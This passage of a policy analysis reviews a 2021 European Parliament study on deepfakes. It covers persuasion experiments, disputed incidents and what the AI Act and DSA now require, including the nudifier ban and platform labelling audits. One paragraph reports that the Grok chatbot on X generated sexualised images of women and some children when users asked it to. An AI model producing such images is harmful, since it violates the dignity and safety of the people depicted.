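In the last days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, for example, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Van Huijstee and colleagues had warned about this timing, which lets a forgery circulate but leaves its target little time to rebut it. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. The video may still have influenced some voters, for instance by keeping supporters at home, but it did not decide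 the election.

### Do deepfakes persuade people?

The study predicts that deepfakes will damage public debate, elections and democratic institutions. It draws on four experimental papers, but they support a narrower claim.

Tom Dobber and colleagues tested persuasion directly in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020). They made a deepfake in which a Dutch Christian Democrat seemed to joke about the crucifixion, and ran an online experiment with 278 people. Those who saw it thought less of the politician than a control group did, but overall the two groups' attitudes to his party were about the same. The European Parliament's study says the experiment also showed a loss of trust in the party, which is true only of a small subgroup, the people the joke was most likely to offend.

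Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether video deceives people better than other media in experiments with 5,750 Americans. Some participants saw a deepfake of an invented political scandal, while others heard it as audio or read about it. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed it, but the other formats were about as convincing. This weakens the argument that deepfakes are uniquely dangerous, since a forger could deceive people about as well with a written story.

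For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw only a deceptive excerpt, and others saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake. About one in six participants believed that Obama had said it, and about a third were unsure. The excerpts made people more uncertain but not significantly more likely to be deceived. People who were more uncertain trusted news on social media less.

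In two experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people tell real videos from fake ones, and made them more likely to call any video fake, including real ones. The Parliament study's executive summary overstates this result as evidence that the "mere existence" of deepfakes feeds distrust in any kind of information, when the experiments tested only explicit warnings and political videos.

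Later research supports one concern raised in the study, that a deepfake can keep influencing people after it is exposed. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake confessions to crimes and other misconduct. Many participants relied on the confession when judging guilt even after being specifically warned that the video was a deepfake, and some did so despite believing the warning.

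The evidence for the liar's dividend is more mixed. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with over 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants learned of a real political scandal and then read a made-up response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, the medium that deepfakes imitate. It did not reduce general trust in the media. Realistic text-to-video tools were not yet widely available when the paper appeared, so people may now be readier to doubt video.

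All these experiments measure reactions to a few items over a short time, so they can't show whether years of forgeries wear down trust in institutions, which is the study's most serious claim about democracy. *Making Sense of Deepfakes* (Staab, 2023) argues that how people judge a deepfake depends partly on what they already believe and whose intentions they trust. A video might therefore do harm by confirming a suspicion, whether or not viewers think it is real.

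### Gabon, Malaysia and the Volkov call

The study offers three recent political incidents as signs of what deepfakes can do. Nobody has shown that any of them involved a deepfake.

In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months when the government released a video of him at the end of 2018. He looked stiff, and a rumour spread that the video was a deepfake meant to hide his illness or death. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, later reappeared in public. Van Huijstee and colleagues write that the deepfake rumour led to the coup attempt, but that claim is too strong. The soldiers said in their broadcast that the address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and a genuine video of a sick man could do that without any talk of forgery.

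The Malaysian example is a mistake. A 2019 video appeared to show a political aide admitting to a sexual relationship with a cabinet minister, who denied it. The study calls the video a deepfake without qualification, but the article it cites has the question "Real or a Deepfake" in its headline. No evidence has emerged that anyone fabricated the confession.

In the third incident, in 2021, several European politicians held video calls with a man they took for Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. News reports called it a deepfake, but the Russian pranksters responsible said they had used a look-alike. "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" accepts that there was "probably" no deepfake.

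These incidents are poor evidence that forged video is powerful. In the Gabonese case, people treated a genuine recording as a fake, which is better evidence of how powerful suspicion can be. Labels on AI-generated content would not have helped there, but honest information about the president's health might have. The politicians who spoke to the false Volkov needed only to confirm the appointment through a contact they already trusted.

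## What did it propose for the AI Act and the DSA, and what became law?

Van Huijstee and colleagues sorted most of their 35 policy options into five "dimensions", ordered from the software to the viewer. The technology dimension covers the companies that build the tools, the creation dimension covers the people who use them, and the circulation dimension covers platforms and other channels. The target dimension covers the person depicted, and the audience dimension covers everyone who sees the result. Three options, on data collection, research and protecting organisations from fraud, fall outside these dimensions.

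"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" argued that regulating the technology would not be enough, partly because the harm depends on how a forgery spreads. A forger can also get a similar result with 3D animation, which a law on AI might not cover. Lawmakers would struggle to define the technology, because it may be impossible to tell in advance whether people will use a particular program for deepfakes.

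The study assigned seven options to the AI Act and seven to the DSA. The table compares them with the law as of early December 2026.

| Option in 2021 | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify which practices are prohibited | AI Act | Partly adopted: the ban on manipulation now mentions deception, and a new ban covers sexual deepfakes |
| Put duties on makers of deepfake tools | AI Act | Adopted: providers must mark output |
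| Treat deepfake technology as high-risk | AI Act | Not adopted |
| Limit the spread of detection technology | AI Act | Not adopted |
| Clarify how to label deepfakes | AI Act | Adopted, mainly through a voluntary code |
| Narrow the exceptions to labelling | AI Act | Partly adopted: art and satire need a light disclosure |
| Ban certain applications | AI Act | Partly adopted: sexual deepfakes without consent, but not political ones |
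| Make platforms detect deepfakes | DSA | Not adopted as a general duty |
| Make platforms detect fake accounts and bots | DSA | Partly adopted: the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risk |
| Establish labelling and take-down procedures | DSA | Take-down adopted; labelling is one suggested measure for the largest platforms |
| Require an appeal procedure | DSA | Adopted |
| Limit platforms' power to judge content alone | DSA | Partly adopted: users can go to outside dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind |
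| Increase transparency | DSA | Partly adopted: platforms report on moderation, with no specific duty for deepfake detection |
| Slow down circulation | DSA | Partly adopted: some limits on targeted advertising, no general brake on sharing |

### Who has to label a deepfake?

Under Article 52(3) of the draft AI Act, only the professional user had to disclose a deepfake. The final Act also places a duty on providers. Article 50(2) requires them to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, for example with metadata or an invisible watermark, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. For the advertising agency and its face-swapping program, this means the program's maker now has to build in the hidden mark, while the agency still has to add the visible label. The maker's duty is close to van Huijstee and colleagues' proposal to make toolmakers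 incorporate labelling features.

The provider's duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and it doesn't cover tools that merely assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, point out that the Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" without defining any of these words. The lack of a definition for "robust" matters because ordinary compression or cropping can destroy a watermark.

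Article 3(60) largely keeps the draft's broad definition of a deepfake, which covers existing objects, places and events as well as people, if the result would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes as a draft, interpret the definition even more broadly. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* that under these guidelines "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, and that the creator need not intend to deceive. A photorealistic picture of an invented person can therefore count as a deepfake. When Rijsbosch and colleagues applied the guidelines to real posts, they found that where to draw the line "remained highly subjective", a concern much like one the 2021 study had raised.

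Van Huijstee and colleagues questioned the draft's exceptions for free expression, art and science, asking whether a satirical deepfake would lose value if viewers knew it was fake. Under the final Act, the maker of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Act keeps the exception for law enforcement.

A potentially larger exception covers people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that it could apply to a large share of social media users. The exception was already in the 2021 draft, inside the definition of "user", but van Huijstee and colleagues missed it. They treated the labelling duty as applying to deepfake creators in general and left personal use out of their list of exceptions.

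"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" also seems to misread the draft's penalties. It says that the draft included no measures against users who failed to label deepfakes, and that Article 71 did not specify whether such a failure was punishable. Article 71 didn't mention Article 52(3), but its fourth paragraph set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching any obligation outside Articles 5 and 10, which would ordinarily include the labelling duty. The wording left a little room for doubt because it referred to the non-compliance "of the AI system" rather than of its user. The final Act removes that doubt by naming Article 50, which contains the labelling duty, and lowers the maximum fine to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

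The study was right that it was unclear what a label should look like. The Commission addressed this in a code of practice, publishing the final version on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). The code offers standard EU icons. The second draft had one icon for wholly generated content and another for human-made content partly altered with AI, according to the analysis in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026). That draft also called for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission has said that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow it (*Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*).

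Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The full set of duties has therefore applied for only a few days.

### High-risk tools and police detectors

Van Huijstee and colleagues thought that "the case can easily be made" for classifying deepfake technology as high-risk, but legislators didn't do so. The classification would have put heavier duties on every provider of such tools, including those who sell dubbing software to film studios. It would probably have done less about free face-swapping programs, because their developers can be anonymous and people already have copies on their computers.

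The final Act also dropped the draft's high-risk entry for police software that detects deepfakes. It kept the entry for systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which could well cover a detector that examines a suspect's recording. The protection for defendants is therefore less explicit. It will also take effect later, because the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk obligations (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

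The proposal to restrict detection technology did not become law either. "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" called it controversial, since it could leave everyone outside law enforcement without a way to check a video. Policy has moved in the opposite direction, with the second draft of the code asking providers to supply detection mechanisms along with their marks.

### Grok and the ban on sexual deepfakes

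In 2021 van Huijstee and colleagues suggested prohibiting specific applications of deepfakes, such as non-consensual pornography and political disinformation. The AI Act of 2024 banned neither by name. It did extend the draft Act's ban on subliminal manipulation to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove for one fake video among many.

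Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA to examine whether it had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks before adding it to the service in the EU. Opening proceedings doesn't establish a breach. Because the case concerns how X managed risk, it could not by itself outlaw such tools elsewhere.

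The Commission had already proposed an amendment to the AI Act, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the Act. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to adopt a position that included a ban on "nudifier" systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

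*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the ban applies to general-purpose generators as well as apps that advertise nudity, because providers must have adequate technical safeguards against such images before they can place a system on the EU market.

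Political disinformation, the study's other example, has no comparable ban. "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" had warned that any such prohibition could deter legitimate speech, and that concern is much stronger for political videos than for fake pornography.

### What platforms must do

The DSA requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content and to decide on each report in a timely and diligent manner. If a report makes the illegality clear, the service is treated as knowing about the content and risks liability if it does nothing. Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise. Except on the smallest platforms, both the person who posted the content and the person who reported it can appeal the platform's decision. They can then go to a certified dispute body or to court.

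The DSA falls short of the study's first option on circulation, which was to make platforms run deepfake detection software. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. Very large platforms, however, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. One way to do so, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to put prominent markings on generated or altered material that falsely appears authentic and give users an easy tool to flag it. The DSA doesn't strictly require this measure, but the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend it, and a platform that ignored it would need another convincing way to reduce the same risk.

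Article 35(1)(k) also deals with the study's point about 3D animation. It covers generated or manipulated content however it was made, so a large platform can't disregard a convincing forgery just because an animator made it without AI.

### What platforms actually label

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the four largest social media platforms from separate companies. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to collect 10,722 public posts through 20 search terms. Fifteen terms concerned risky subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and five concerned AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, and at least two judged each post.

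The sample included 75 identified deepfakes. Of the 43 that came from searches on risky subjects, only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

In September the team also made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled automatically within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
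| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of their origin, so the platforms often failed to act on information they already had. The platforms also commonly removed those signs after upload, which makes it harder for the next platform to recognise a copy.

The 33% figure is imprecise. With 43 deepfakes, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 47%, and the researchers could have missed the best forgeries, which would be unlikely to carry labels. Many of the posts date from before Article 50 applied, and the upload test took place during the grace period for existing tools, so a repeat in 2027 would be a fairer test of the AI Act. But the result is already poor for the DSA's risk duties, which have bound most of these platforms since 2023.

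Labelling may also matter less in practice than the legal debate suggests. Platforms have to file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and Sekwenz counted about 153 million statements on "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Around 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and only 1.4 million for labels. In 98% of cases, platforms acted on their own initiative rather than in response to users or trusted flaggers. A serious limitation is that platforms chose the "synthetic media" heading themselves, and may have removed an AI-made image for nudity or spam rather than because it was artificial.

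### Laws outside the two acts

Two other EU laws address issues that the study raised. The 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexual images of a person and then publishing them without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Governments have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law. The regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires advertisers to disclose who paid for an advertisement and restricts targeting based on personal data. It does not include the complete ban on deepfakes in political advertising that the study had offered as an option.

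### Did the study influence the law?

Several of the study's options match the law because they were already in the drafts. The Commission's December 2020 proposal for the DSA included appeals, trusted flaggers and outside dispute bodies, and "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" acknowledges that the AI Act and DSA proposals already covered some of its options. It also notes that the Parliament had already called for a labelling requirement in February 2019.

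The study is more likely to have influenced the rule on marking deepfakes on large platforms. The Parliament proposed a mandatory version in January 2022, six months after it received the study, and negotiators then softened it into Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA. The timing fits, but no available evidence connects the amendment to the study. The AI Act's marking duty for providers appeared after ChatGPT and image generators had become popular, and their popularity is enough to explain it. For the ban on nudifiers, Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* (2026) credits Michael McNamara, the Irish Member who steered the amendment through the Parliament.

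The study's short options brief, which busy Members were more likely to read, is also less clear on this point than the full study. The full study concludes that some deepfakes would meet the conditions for prohibited practices. Under the same heading, the brief says only that some appear to meet the criteria for "high-risk applications", which the Act permits.

### What could the journalist do today?

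The journalist in the first scenario, whose enemies put her face into a pornographic video, has more options than she did in 2021. She can report the video to each platform that hosts it. The platform must tell her its decision and how to challenge it, but the DSA sets no fixed deadline. Van Huijstee and colleagues suggested that platforms handle reports from the affected person first. The DSA reserves that priority for trusted flaggers, so she may get a faster answer by asking one to report the video for her.

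She can complain about the toolmaker to the national authority that enforces the AI Act. If the company supplied a program without adequate safeguards after 2 December 2026, it risks a very large fine. She would receive none of that money, and the authority may find that the attacker used a free program with no company behind it.

She can also demand that the attacker erase the video and pay compensation under data protection law, and she can go to the police. Whether making and sharing the video is a specific crime depends on her country until the 2024 directive takes full effect. She needs the attacker's name for all of this. The DSA sets rules for authorities ordering platforms to hand over user information, but it doesn't give her the right to learn who is behind an account. If the attacker acted in a purely personal capacity, the AI Act's duties for deployers won't apply to him.

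She also has to deal with copies of the video. A court that finds content illegal can order a platform to remove identical copies, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019. Without such an order, she has to find and report each new upload herself. Sites outside the EU may ignore her reports, and she can't see what people forward in private chats. Labelling the video as a deepfake would hardly help, because viewers would still be watching a sexual video with her face in it.
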